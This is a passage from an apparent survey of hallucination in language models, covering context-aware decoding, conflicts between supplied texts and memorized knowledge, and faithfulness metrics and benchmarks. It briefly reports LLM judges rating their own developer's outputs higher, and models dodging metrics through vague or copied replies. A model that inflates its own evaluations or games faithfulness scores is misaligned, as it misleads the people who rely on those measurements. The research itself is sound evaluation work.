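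This makes the method a useful test of what went wrong. The text had already made "London" 40 times as probable, so it had affected the output, but not enough to outweigh the memorized answer. If the text had had no effect, the two runs would be identical, the fraction would equal 1 for every word, and the correction would do nothing. So when the method fixes a conflict, the text was already influencing the output, but too weakly to override memorized knowledge.

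The method can also favor unsupported additions, because it rewards any word that the text makes more probable, even if the text doesn't support it. Suppose the text is the sentence about surfing waves in the ocean, and the next word is either "ocean" or "Pacific". Reading the sentence might raise the probability of "ocean" from 0.30 to 0.50 and that of "Pacific" from 0.10 to 0.30. With $\alpha=1$, "ocean" then scores about 0.83 and "Pacific" scores 0.90. The correction ranks "Pacific" first because the model associates it with the sentence, even though the sentence doesn't mention it.

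Yu and colleagues tested a related method on dialogue, but theirs removes the conversation instead of the text. Their second run keeps the supplied text and the latest question $q$ and drops the rest of the history. The program then picks the word with the highest value of

$$P(w\mid H,K)-\lambda_i\,P(w\mid q,K),\qquad \lambda_i=0.3^{\,i-1}$$

where $i$ is the word's position in the reply. The weight is 1 for the first word, 0.3 for the second and 0.09 for the third, so the correction mostly affects how a reply begins. The aim is to suppress material that the text would trigger whatever the conversation was about.

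With GLM, a 10-billion-parameter Chinese model, the method reduced the share of replies with false content from 39.0% to 17.3% and raised the share of factual replies from 46.1% to 61.7%. The improvement was smaller when people chatted freely with the model, with the average hallucination score falling from 0.226 to 0.191 on a scale from 0 to 1. Both measures assess whether replies are true, and the researchers counted a true addition as factual even if the supplied text didn't support it.

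This result suggests that memorized knowledge does not explain every hallucination. Context-aware decoding strengthens the influence of the text, while this method reduces the influence that the text has on its own. If both can reduce errors, some hallucinations must come from too little attention to the text and others from too much attention to its irrelevant parts. Augenstein reports that no technique was best overall in a comparison of many techniques for improving the use of supplied texts, as we would expect if the errors have several causes.

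### When memory is the better guide

All of these methods treat following the supplied text as success. In the capitals test, however, the model that answers "Warsaw" is correct, even though its answer is unfaithful to the text.

Which source deserves more trust depends on how reliable each one is. Suppose that the text gives the right answer with probability $t$ and the model's memory with probability $m$, that their errors are independent, and that only one answer can be right. If the two disagree, memory is more likely to be right than the text when

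$$m(1-t)>t(1-m),\quad\text{that is,}\quad m>t$$

GPT-5.5 answered 62% of Jeripity Venkata's questions correctly without a supplied text. If it could not estimate its chances on a particular question, it should override a text only when texts of that kind are right less than 62% of the time. Few organizations would give customers a text that unreliable. But for a question such as the capital of Poland, the probability $m$ that the model's memory is correct is close to 1, so it should answer from memory even if almost any web page disagrees.

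A model has to judge $m$ for itself, and Cheang and colleagues found that answers based on a misleading association are hard to tell from correct ones. A model that overrides texts when it is confident would therefore sometimes replace a true statement with a common misconception. The independence assumption can also fail, because a falsehood that is widespread on the web can appear in both the corpus and the retrieved page, leaving no conflict for the model to detect.

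Users sometimes want the model to follow a false text. Someone who asks about a novel in which London is the capital of Poland wants the answer "London", and so does an editor who asks what a draft with the same error says before correcting it. Jeripity Venkata's experiment shows that instructions can determine whether the model follows the text or its own knowledge in such cases. He suggests that operators could protect assistants against planted falsehoods by telling them to check unverified sources against their own knowledge, but he didn't test this against a deliberate attack.

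When the user wants the truth and the text looks wrong, the model can give both the text's claim and the one it has memorized. For example, it can reply that the document names London as Poland's capital but that the capital is Warsaw. The second half of this reply is still unfaithful under the strict definition, but the reader can see which claim comes from the document. This works only if the model has memorized something that contradicts the text. When bixonimania was new, a model would have had no memorized facts about the disease to compare with the hoax papers, and could have detected the hoax only from statements in the papers that they were made up.

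## How faithfulness to a supplied text is measured

Trained people are the best judges of whether a reply is faithful to the supplied text, but even with practice they need more than a minute per reply, so large studies mostly use automatic scores. These scores measure something easier to compute, such as how many words the reply shares with the text, and they are wrong when a reply has that property but the text doesn't support it.

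### Attributable to Identified Sources

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) sets out Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), a procedure for human annotators. The annotator first reads the reply and the earlier conversation, without the supplied text, and decides whether the reply is understandable. If it is, the annotator reads the supplied text $P$ and decides whether it would be accurate to say "According to $P$, $s$", where $s$ is the content of the reply. The whole reply fails if any detail in it is unsupported.

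In their main example, a person asks for George Harrison's first solo album, and the system names *Wonderwall Music*. The person asks how old he was when it came out, and the system replies "he was 25 years old". Nobody can check this reply alone, because it doesn't say who "he" is. Adding Harrison's name isn't enough, because the sentence still wouldn't say when he was 25. The annotator has to expand the reply to "George Harrison was 25 years old when 'Wonderwall Music' was released". The supplied text gives his date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the release date as November 1968, so the expanded sentence counts as supported.

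Let $c$ be the context, meaning the conversation so far and the current date, and let $E(c,s)$ be the expanded reply, which linguists call an explicature. The reply is attributable to $P$ if

- the annotator can work out $E(c,s)$ from the context,
- $E(c,s)$ is a statement that makes sense by itself, and not a question, and
- a typical hearer would agree that "According to $P$, $E(c,s)$".

Whether a text supports a reply can depend on the current date. George Harrison died on 29 November 2001, so a text that gives this date has supported the reply "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" only since late 2016.

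This test is a little looser than strict entailment because it is based on what a typical hearer would accept, including inferences that use simple arithmetic and common sense. Like entailment, it does not depend on whether $P$ is true. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues leave source quality to a separate assessment.

They hide the text in the first stage because annotators who can see it tend to forgive an unclear reply. As an answer to the question about Harrison's age, "The band was The Beatles" fails at this stage because the annotator can't tell which band it refers to.

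Five annotators judged each reply. Their agreement on whether the text supported it, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.79 on Wizard of Wikipedia and 0.76 on QReCC, a set of question-and-answer conversations. Their agreement with two of the researchers, who served as experts and labeled 50 QReCC replies, was lower, at 0.54. The experts were usually stricter. In one case, the annotators accepted a reply that the experts did not, where the question and reply were about John Adams but the supporting sentence in the document named only "adams".

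To check the procedure, the researchers fine-tuned T5 on QReCC with and without the document in its input. The document supported about 88% of the understandable replies from the models that were given it and 22% to 25% of those from the models that weren't. A reply can therefore pass AIS even if the model was never given the document.

### Word overlap

The cheapest automatic score counts shared words. Its inputs are the reply and the supplied text, and its simplest form is lexical precision:

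$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{words of the reply that also occur in the text}}{\text{all words of the reply}}$$

Recall is the share of the text's words that occur in the reply. F1, a common summary, combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$.

Rashkin, Reitter and colleagues found, when testing their control tokens, that precision correlates strongly with human ratings of faithfulness. This makes sense for Wizard of Wikipedia, where many unsupported replies are personal stories with many words that don't appear in the text. But the researchers also point out that dropping "not" from a sentence reverses its meaning while precision stays high.

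The score can be higher for an unfaithful reply than for a faithful one. In one case, the supplied text said that French cuisine "was heavily influenced by Italian cuisine", and a dialogue model replied "in that time italian cuisine was influenced by french cuisine". The reply reverses who influenced whom, but nine of its ten words occur in the source sentence, so its precision is 90%. The faithful paraphrase "Back then, Italy shaped how the French cooked" shares only the word "French" with the source, so its precision is 12.5% (one word in eight).

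A model can get a perfect precision score by copying a sentence from the text, regardless of what the person asked. Some of the models with control tokens did much the same.

BLEU and ROUGE, two older scores, count matching sequences of words and have the same weakness. BERTScore compares learned representations of words, so it gives some credit for synonyms.

### A benchmark for the metrics themselves

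Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems*, built BEGIN, a benchmark for testing metrics rather than dialogue models. It contains 12,288 replies from four models, each fine-tuned separately on Wizard of Wikipedia, CMU-DoG and TopicalChat. Three annotators labeled each reply as fully supported, not fully supported or generic, with an agreement (alpha) of 0.7. About 70% of the replies were not fully supported. In a pilot, the researchers tried to separate contradictions, unsupported additions and off-topic replies, but annotators found these categories too hard to tell apart.

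They then sorted the replies by the average length of the stretches copied from the text. On every metric, unsupported replies that copied a lot scored higher on average than supported replies that paraphrased. A developer who picks the model with the best score may therefore pick the one that copies most.

The metrics also did worse on longer texts. Supported replies scored clearly higher than unsupported ones on Wizard of Wikipedia, which has the shortest texts, but the two scored nearly the same on CMU-DoG and TopicalChat. This seriously limits the metrics' usefulness for assistants that answer from whole documents.

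### Entailment classifiers

An entailment classifier takes the supplied text as a premise and the reply as a hypothesis, and assigns a probability to each of three labels: entailment, contradiction and neutral (neither). Only a reply labeled entailment counts as faithful. The classifier is usually a pretrained model such as RoBERTa, fine-tuned on MNLI, a large general collection of labeled sentence pairs. Unlike a word-overlap measure, it can in principle distinguish "A influenced B" from "B influenced A".

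These classifiers did poorly on BEGIN. A T5 trained on MNLI had an average F1 of 34.6 out of 100 across the three labels. Training on 8,000 purpose-made examples raised this to 45.9, and no classifier exceeded 46. Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues explain that models trained on general entailment data mostly learn to spot contradictions, but unsupported replies also include additions that don't contradict the supplied text.

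However, part of the failure probably comes from treating "contradiction" as unsupported and "neutral" as generic. If a model adds that a singer likes tea, and the text doesn't mention tea, the correct entailment label is "neutral", but the benchmark counts the claim about tea as an error.

Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues used only two labels, faithful and unfaithful. They trained RoBERTa on about 34,000 replies from their work on FaithDial, the corrected version of Wizard of Wikipedia. About 14,000 were original replies that workers had marked as hallucinated, and 20,000 were faithful, most of them rewritten. The classifier labelled 71.6% of BEGIN correctly, compared with 61.1% for the same model trained on MNLI.

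The 71.6% is less impressive given that a program that rejected every reply would be right at least 70% of the time if the test had the same mix of labels as the full benchmark. Some of the gain over MNLI could also come from rejecting more replies rather than judging them better.

### Q², step by step

Q² breaks a reply into small pieces and checks each one by asking a question about it. Honovich, Choshen and colleagues (2021) give the example of a reply that begins "coffee is very acidic" and adds that it has stimulating effects on humans. The supplied text supports the second claim but says that coffee is slightly acidic.

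1. A program marks the names and noun phrases in the reply. One of them is "coffee".
2. A question generator, a fine-tuned T5, writes a question that "coffee" should answer: "What is very acidic?"
3. A second model answers this question from the reply. If its answer isn't "coffee", the program discards the question as faulty.
4. The same model looks for an answer in the supplied text. It finds none, because the text doesn't describe anything as very acidic.
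5. The program compares the two answers. With no answer from the text, the question scores 0.

When the text does provide an answer, an identical one scores 1. If the wording differs, an entailment classifier compares the two answers, each with the question attached. "Los Angeles" then matches "LA" and scores 1, while a contradictory answer scores 0. If the classifier picks "neutral", the score is the word overlap between the answers. For a reply with $n$ valid questions, whose scores are $m_1,\dots,m_n$,

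$$Q^2=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}m_i$$

Unlike other scores, Q² uses questions that show where a reply went wrong. In a conversation about giant pandas, the text called the panda a "conservation reliant vulnerable species", and the model wrote that pandas "are reliant on vulnerable species". Q² generated the question "What are they reliant on?", found the answer "conservation" in the text instead of "vulnerable species", and scored the question 0. A measure of word overlap would have missed the error because the reply shares so many words with the text.

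To validate Q², Honovich and colleagues labeled replies from two older dialogue systems until they had 300 consistent and 300 inconsistent ones. With a cutoff of 0.5, Q² classified 77.3% correctly, compared with 65.3% for an entailment classifier applied to the whole reply. Q² flagged 86.7% of the inconsistent replies but also about a third of the consistent ones.

Q² did much better at ranking systems. The researchers simulated five systems in which between 5% and 25% of the replies were inconsistent, and Q²'s scores had an average correlation of 0.98 with the human labels. Even word overlap reached 0.88, because errors on individual replies tend to cancel out over hundreds of them, though BLEU reached only 0.31.

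The validation set was also easier than real conversation in one respect, because the researchers left out consistent replies that were only chit-chat. Q² could not form a valid question for 6% to 8% of the selected replies, compared with about 20% of a random sample. When it cannot form one, it falls back on the entailment classifier.

Chit-chat can also cause false alarms. One model wrote "purple is my favorite color. it's between red and blue", and the text supported the second sentence. Q² discards questions that contain words such as "my", but it kept "What is purple?", which the reply answered with "my favorite color" and the text answered differently. Pronouns also cause trouble, because Q² doesn't replace them with what they refer to before it writes questions about a reply such as "he was 25 years old". Honovich and colleagues found in early experiments that doing so let Q² cover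 more replies.

### Partly hallucinated replies

Because Q² is an average, a reply with three supported details and one invented one can score 0.75 and pass, whereas AIS would fail it. Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues suspected this weakness when they compared T5 models fine-tuned on the original and the corrected conversations. Human judges found less than half as many hallucinated replies from the model trained on the corrected conversations, but its Q² score was only slightly higher, at 79.5 against 75.2. A model that imitates the crowdworkers' mixtures of fact and personal remark would produce many partly supported replies, which Q² can pass.

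The table compares the FaithDial classifier and Q² with human judges on the model fine-tuned on the corrected conversations. A higher Q² score is better, while the other two columns count failures.

| Test conversations | Hallucinated, by human judges | Unfaithful, by the classifier | Q² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corrected Wizard of Wikipedia | 23.2% | 4.3% | 79.5 |
| Original Wizard of Wikipedia | 24.2% | 7.7% | 79.7 |
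| TopicalChat | 41.0% | 59.3% | 67.1 |
| CMU-DoG | 48.4% | 21.8% | 57.3 |

The classifier missed most of the hallucinations on Wizard of Wikipedia and reported too many on TopicalChat. It also scored the model much better on CMU-DoG than on TopicalChat, though people found it slightly worse on CMU-DoG. This is possibly because most of the classifier's faithful training examples came from the same rewriting project as the model's training data. The classifier may have learned to recognize the style of the rewritten replies, which the model imitates whether or not its claims have support. Q² matched the human judgments more closely here, presumably because this model mixes facts and personal remarks less often.

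### Language models as judges

TRUE, a 2022 comparison by Honovich and others, tested faithfulness metrics on 11 datasets and measured how well they judged individual texts rather than whole systems. Large entailment models and question-based methods performed best and had complementary strengths. The newer alternative is to give a general language model the supplied text and the reply and ask whether the reply is faithful to the text.

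Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) use judges of this kind for a Google benchmark, described in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*. They explain that specialized classifiers can handle only short texts or can't do the reasoning the task needs. One of their prompts has the judge label each sentence of a response as supported, unsupported, contradictory or not in need of support, which covers greetings, questions and opinions. "I absolutely love to surf" might therefore pass as an opinion, though Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues count it as a hallucination.

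A judge model's verdicts depend heavily on the wording of its prompt. The researchers tried seven prompts on about 400 responses that people had labeled. With a prompt adapted from SimpleQA, GPT-4o accepted 98% of the unsupported responses. With a prompt that required a strict verdict on every sentence, it accepted 32% of them but rejected 17% of the supported ones.

In December 2025, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues replaced the judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) and tested the new judges on 320 labeled responses. They chose the judges by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported responses. The counts in the table are calculated from their published rates, and the last row shows a judge that accepts every response, for comparison.

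| Judge | Macro-F1 | Accuracy | Unsupported responses caught | Supported responses rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.3 | 75.9% | 33 of 68 | 42 of 252 |
| GPT-5 | 65.2 | 71.6% | 46 of 68 | 69 of 252 |
| Accept everything | 44.1 | 78.8% | 0 of 68 | 0 of 252 |

A judge that accepts every response would get the highest accuracy, since most of the responses were supported, but it would catch no errors. Macro-F1 penalizes such a judge. The judges from the first version of the benchmark, with their original prompt, scored between 53 and 60 on the same responses, so the new judges are an improvement. Still, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed more than half of the unsupported responses, and GPT-5 wrongly rejected more than a quarter of the supported ones.

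Judges also tend to favor outputs from their own developer's models. Jacovi and colleagues found that models rated their own outputs 3.23% higher on average than those of other models, so the benchmark averages verdicts from different companies' judges.

### Evasive, generic and copied replies

A model can avoid unsupported claims by saying almost nothing or by reciting the text. The measures treat these two tactics differently.

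| Measure | Generic or evasive reply | Sentence copied from the text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AIS | Has no separate label for it | Passes if it is understandable |
| Word overlap | Low score | Highest possible precision |
| Entailment classifier | Usually "neutral", so no pass | Passes |
| Q² | Often has no valid question, and a "neutral" verdict then gives 0.5 | Scores close to 1 |
| FACTS Grounding | Fails if the judges agree that it ignores the request | Passes if it answers the request |

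On BEGIN, the overlap and similarity scores typically rated generic replies even lower than unsupported ones, and Q² did not distinguish between the two. Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues think generic replies should score higher than unsupported ones, since "I don't know about that" is better than an invented fact, so they made "generic" a separate label.

FACTS Grounding disqualifies evasive responses in a separate step. In one example, a person asks for the main reasons a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, and the model replies that the company "faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue". The financial report supports this, but the reply gives no reasons. In the first version, a response failed only if all three judges considered it inadequate. Disqualification lowered the models' scores by 1% to 5%. The judges were not very good at this, with macro-F1 scores between 55 and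 61 against human labels, so requiring all three to agree probably lets many vague answers through.

None of the automatic measures in the table penalizes copying itself. Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues instead had people score each faithful reply for cooperativeness and for how far it reworded the text. On a T5 fine-tuned on the original conversations, control tokens cut the hallucination rate from 55.8% to 44.2%, which a benchmark reporting only that rate would count as an improvement, but cooperativeness fell from 2.97 to 1.97 on a four-point scale.

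### Scores on FACTS Grounding

FACTS Grounding has 1,719 prompts, half of them private so that developers can't train on them. Each prompt contains a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request that calls for a long answer, and an instruction to use only the document. People wrote the requests, which cover subjects such as finance, medicine and law. A response counts as accurate if it addresses the request and the document supports all its claims.

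The table gives results from December 2025 for some of the 15 models that Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues tested. Developers have since released newer models. The last column gives results from a separate closed-book test, in which the models answered factual questions from memory.

| Model | Grounding | Closed-book accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% | 30.7% |
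| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% | 30.6% |
| Grok 4 | 54.7% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% | 43.2% |
| o3 | 36.2% | 57.1% |
| o4-mini | 29.3% | 20.5% |

Higher closed-book accuracy did not make a model more faithful to the documents. Gemini 2.5 Flash had less than half the closed-book accuracy of Gemini 3 Pro but was about as faithful. OpenAI's o3 had almost twice the closed-book accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash but about half its grounding score. Newer models were not always more faithful either. Gemini 3 Pro's grounding score was 5 points below Gemini 2.5 Pro's, and GPT-5.1's was almost 20 points below GPT-5's.

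The four highest scores went to models from Google and OpenAI, which also made the two judges. Judge bias toward models from the same company may have raised these scores a little, but it can't explain much of the ranking, since OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini had the two lowest scores.

These percentages don't directly estimate how often a model is faithful, so they are more useful for comparing models under the same judges. If the judges made errors at the same rates as in their test, a model whose responses were all supported would score about 78%, and one with no supported responses would score about 42%. Two models scored below 42%, so the error rates evidently vary between models, although disqualified responses may explain part of those low scores. The best model scored 83.6% on the first version of the benchmark, but that version used older judges on the same prompts, so the higher score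 doesn't mean that models became less faithful during 2025.

The documents come from the web, so the models may also have seen them in pretraining. Jacovi and colleagues reply that the requests are new and that the instructions forbid outside knowledge. That is a fair defense of the benchmark as a test of whether the document supports the answer. But a model that has memorized a document can give a fully supported answer without depending on the copy in the prompt, much like the T5 that replied without ever seeing its document.

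### Benchmarks with several turns

Each test in FACTS Grounding consists of one request and one answer. In a longer conversation, a model also has to keep track of what pronouns like "it" refer to and avoid building on its own earlier mistakes.

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the sources a model cites support its claims. It uses 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and coding, each followed by further turns. The model has to cite sources for the factual claims in its answer. A judge then searches the web, opens the cited sources, including PDFs, and checks the claims against them. The best setup, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, still had a hallucination rate of about 30%. Even with search, models often made claims that the cited material didn't support.

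In HalluHard, the model chooses its own sources, so the benchmark also tests whether it finds good ones. This means the 30% is not comparable with a FACTS Grounding score, where every model gets the same document. Requiring citations makes the judge's task clearer because they show which source should support each claim.

*K-FinHallu* (2026) tests programs that detect hallucinations, as BEGIN does, but with Korean conversations about finance. Two language models, one playing the user and one the assistant, first produce faithful conversations, and the researchers then insert errors of known types. They rewrite the user's questions with pronouns and omissions so that a detector has to read the earlier turns. AIS handles the same difficulty by expanding "he was 25 years old". For some questions, the researchers chose passages that look relevant but don't contain the answer, and checked them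 by hand.

Inserting errors lets researchers label them with certainty and little effort, but a detector that finds inserted errors may do worse on those that models make on their own. *K-FinHallu* also replaces its ten passages with new ones at each turn. After at least four turns, it adds a question that asks the assistant to reconfirm an earlier answer. If the passage that supported that answer is gone, a correct confirmation may have support only in the conversation. That reply would be unfaithful if only the current passages count as evidence, but faithful under MTRAG's rule, which also counts earlier turns.

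## Separating factual error from unfaithfulness and finding its cause

A faithfulness score doesn't measure whether a reply is true, and neither faithfulness nor factuality scores reveal why the model produced it. We need evidence from outside the conversation to judge whether the reply is true. To find the cause, we need to rerun the model under different conditions and, if possible, search its training data.

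### Checking claims one at a time

A reply often contains several claims, which can fail in different ways. Suppose a model is given the sentence "George Harrison's first solo album was *Wonderwall Music*" and replies: "It was *Wonderwall Music*, a film soundtrack. It came out in 1970, and I play it every Sunday."

| Claim in the reply | Does the text support it? | Is it true? |
| --- | --- | --- |
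| His first solo album was *Wonderwall Music* | yes | yes |
| It is a film soundtrack | no | yes |
| It came out in 1970 | no | no (1968) |
| The model plays it every Sunday | no | no |

The text supports one of the reply's four claims, but two of them are true. A single label for the whole reply would not show that the main answer is both true and supported by the text.

FActScore, published by Min and colleagues in 2023, popularized this kind of check for truth. It uses a language model to split a generated biography into short claims, then compares each one with Wikipedia. The score is the share of claims that Wikipedia supports.

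A model can get a high share by making very few claims. LongWiki, a closed-book task in the HalluLens benchmark, therefore also rewards the amount of information. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, describe the score. If a reply makes $N$ claims and retrieved Wikipedia passages support $S$ of them, then

$$P=\frac{S}{N},\qquad R=\min\!\left(\frac{S}{K},1\right),\qquad F_1@K=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

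where $K$ is a quota, set at 32 claims. A reply with four claims, all supported, scores 0.22. A reply with 40 claims, 10 of them unsupported, scores 0.83. That may be reasonable for an encyclopedia article, but in a conversation four true claims are usually better than forty with ten errors.

Checking claims against Wikipedia also tests for support, with a much larger reference, so it counts a true claim as an error if Wikipedia lacks it. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* points out that splitting an answer into claims doesn't settle whether to test them for support or for truth. HalluHard, the benchmark of multi-turn conversations, uses the open web instead, which covers more facts but also contains more falsehoods.

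### The same answers under two instructions

Valjakka and colleagues measured how much it matters whether answers are judged by support or by truth. They had three small open models from 2024 each answer 300 questions from TriviaQA, HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) and TruthfulQA. One person labeled all 900 answers for truth and found hallucinations in 401 (45%). A second person independently labeled 300 of them and agreed on 271, for a kappa of 0.808 (95% confidence interval 0.729 to 0.879).

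Seven language models then judged the same 900 answers under different prompts. One prompt tested for support, so the judge had to flag any claim that the short reference answer did not support, without using outside knowledge. Another tested for truth, so the judge had to flag only contradictions and specific false details. The figures in the table are calculated from the published error counts.

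| Judge | Flagged, support prompt | Flagged, truth prompt | Disagreements with the annotator, support prompt | Disagreements, truth prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 48% | 385 | 123 |
| GPT-5-mini | 71% | 44% | 270 | 124 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70% | 42% | 326 | 217 |
| GPT-5-nano | 58% | 42% | 222 | 155 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 58% | 35% | 242 | 187 |
| Llama-3-8B | 57% | 19% | 324 | 286 |
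| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49% | 44% | 127 | 112 |

GPT-5.4, used as the judge, put the hallucination rate for the same answers at 86% with the support prompt and 48% with the truth prompt. With the support prompt, it flagged 381 of the 499 answers the annotator had accepted and missed only 4 of the 401 false ones. With the truth prompt, it wrongly flagged 76 and missed 47. The truth prompt did not help every judge this much. It made Llama-3-8B so lenient that it missed 260 of the 401 false answers.

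Claude Opus 4.7 labeled the answers similarly under both prompts. Two strong judges can apparently interpret the same instruction about support very differently, and the reason isn't clear from the experiment.

The truth prompt was also longer and more detailed, which might have accounted for the improvement. To check this, the researchers gave GPT-5-mini a detailed version of the support prompt and a short version of the truth prompt. The extra detail in the prompts made no measurable difference, so the improvement came from the change of criterion. In another test, the researchers removed the additional details from answers, and the share of correct answers that the support prompt flagged fell from 52.9% to 23.2%. True elaborations therefore explain more than half, but not all, of these false alarms.

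An entailment classifier was even stricter than the language models, flagging 468 of the 499 correct answers, because a reference of a few words entails very little. ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap, mostly made the opposite error, accepting false answers.

These false alarms are errors only if the aim is to measure truth. The researchers did not have people label whether the answers were supported, so the experiment doesn't show which prompt is better for measuring faithfulness. The judges also had no evidence beyond the reference answer. They presumably used memorized knowledge to assess added details, so a judge that has learned the same falsehood as the model would accept it.

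The results may be worse for longer replies. Under the truth prompt, the three best judges disagreed with the annotator on 4% to 5% of answers of up to 32 tokens, but on 18% to 19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more. Many chat assistant replies are at least that long.

### Finding the cause of one bad reply

Suppose that the model has the sentence about *Wonderwall Music* and still names *All Things Must Pass* as Harrison's first solo album. Five checks can narrow down the cause:

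1. Compare the reply with the supplied text. Here the text contradicts it, so the reply is unfaithful. If the text had supported it, any error would already be in the text.
2. Compare the reply with the world. Here it is false. A true reply that contradicts the text would suggest that the text is wrong and the model knew better.
3. Ask the question closed-book, in about ten different wordings, without the text or the earlier conversation.
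4. Swap the text for one that gives a different answer, and repeat the original conversation.
5. Search the pretraining corpus for the right and the wrong pairing.

The table gives the most likely meaning of each result in the last three checks.

| Check | Result | What it suggests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Closed-book | The same false answer almost every time | The model has memorized a falsehood or a misleading association |
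| Closed-book | The correct answer | The model knows the fact, so the problem is in how it used the text or the conversation, or in a habit from fine-tuning |
| Closed-book | A different answer each time | The model is guessing |
| Text swap | The reply follows the new text | The model can use a text for this question, and the original error may have been a chance result of sampling |
| Text swap | The reply stays the same | Memorized knowledge or an earlier turn is overriding the text |
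| Corpus search | The false pairing is more common | Pretraining bias is a plausible cause |
| Corpus search | The correct pairing is more common, or neither occurs | The cause is more likely to be elsewhere |

The new text in the swap should name a third album, such as *Electronic Sound*. If it named *All Things Must Pass*, the model would give the same answer whether it followed the text or its memory. Running the original conversation several times also helps, because a model that samples its words may make an error only occasionally.

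A swap is less useful for an unsupported addition, such as the "Pacific" in the conversation about surfing. An evaluator can edit the text to contradict the addition, for example by placing the waves in the Atlantic. If the model still adds "Pacific", it is probably relying on memorized knowledge, but if it stops, memory may still have been the source of the original addition.

### What closed-book questions reveal

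Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) made the closed-book check systematic in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*. They asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA, then repeated each question with different wording, instructions and sampling settings. They call an error a "semantic illusion" if any of these variations produces the right answer and a "confabulation" if none does. Cases where the model admits uncertainty and never gives the right answer form a separate category.

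| Type of error | Answer-only instructions | With an added option to say "I don't know" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Some variation gives the right answer | 62% | 64% |
| No variation gives the right answer | 36% | 4% |
| The model expresses uncertainty | 2% | 32% |

Most errors therefore did not come from a complete lack of knowledge. The option to decline also turned nearly all the persistent errors into admissions of uncertainty. This suggests many of these errors were guesses rather than firmly memorized falsehoods, although one admission across all the variations was enough to move an error into the last row.

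The test sets a low bar for counting an answer as known. For questions in the first row, typically only one paraphrase in six to eight produced the right answer, and a model could guess that often by luck when there are few plausible answers. Recording how often each answer appears is better for diagnosis. About ten paraphrases are usually enough, since Kim and colleagues found that the labels from ten agreed well with those from thirty (a kappa of about 0.8).

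These categories help predict which remedies will work. Methods that use uncertainty to find and fix errors corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions but only 4% of the confabulations. Methods that add outside information corrected only about 20% of the confabulations, perhaps because the added information often lacked the missing fact. Kim and colleagues also audited 91 papers on hallucination and found that most of the papers calling for external knowledge had never tested whether rephrasing the question was enough.

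Measuring the model's uncertainty about its original answer may not reliably replace these repeated questions. Agnimo and colleagues tested 46 uncertainty measures on three older models and found that the link between uncertainty and hallucination was often weak and varied with the model and the task. Cheang and colleagues found much the same for errors caused by strong associations, which a model can make with as much confidence as a correct answer.

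### When the model knows the answer

If a model answers correctly closed-book but wrongly in the conversation, something in the prompt is probably misleading it. *When the Wrong Key Wins* extends its keyword-removal test into a detector for such errors. The detector removes the most influential keyword, then tests the effect of the remaining ones. The model often switches to the right answer if its original answer was wrong, but is more often left undecided if it was right.

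A classifier trained on these patterns scored 0.910 at detecting Llama-3.1-8B's errors on scientist questions whose facts the model had learned (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). SelfCheckGPT, which checks repeated answers for disagreement, scored 0.593. On the full set of questions, which includes facts the model hadn't learned, the keyword method fell to 0.794. It works best when there are two clear candidate answers, so open-ended conversation would be a harder test.

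The same researchers sorted errors into four types. The table compares TriviaQA with DROP, a benchmark in which the model answers from a supplied passage.

| Type of error | TriviaQA | DROP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong knowledge: the model has learned a false answer | 47.6% | 8.6% |
| Missing knowledge | 37.4% | 24.0% |
| Distraction: something in the prompt outweighs what the model knows | 11.2% | 57.0% |
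| Unstable reasoning: the answer changes between attempts | 2.4% | 9.8% |

Comparing answers with outside evidence is the best way to detect wrong knowledge, because the model may repeat it with complete confidence. Repeated sampling can reveal missing knowledge and unstable reasoning, and removing keywords can reveal a distraction. The researchers used different rules to assign the types on each benchmark, so the percentages are only roughly comparable. Still, they suggest that supplying a passage changes the typical error, making false memories much less common than misuse of the prompt's contents.

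### One hundred replies

A single hallucination rate combines errors that have different causes and need different fixes. In an invented example, people check 100 replies from a customer-service bot, each containing one claim.

| | True | False | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The text supports the claim | 62 | 8 | 70 |
| The text doesn't support the claim | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

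The bot's hallucination rate is 30% if we count replies with unsupported claims, 20% if we count those with false claims, 38% if we count those with either fault, and 12% if we count only those with both.

The 8 supported but false replies come from errors in the texts, so the company should correct its pages. The 18 unsupported but true replies might be harmless or even helpful, but a bank that promises to answer only from its own pages would want to prevent them.

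Suppose the developer then gets the bot to state only what its text supports. The rate of unsupported claims falls from 30% to zero, but some replies may still be false. If the texts behind the 12 unsupported and false replies were accurate, those replies become true. But if 5 of the 18 unsupported but true replies had corrected an error in the text, those 5 become false. Together with the original 8, that leaves 13 false replies out of 100.

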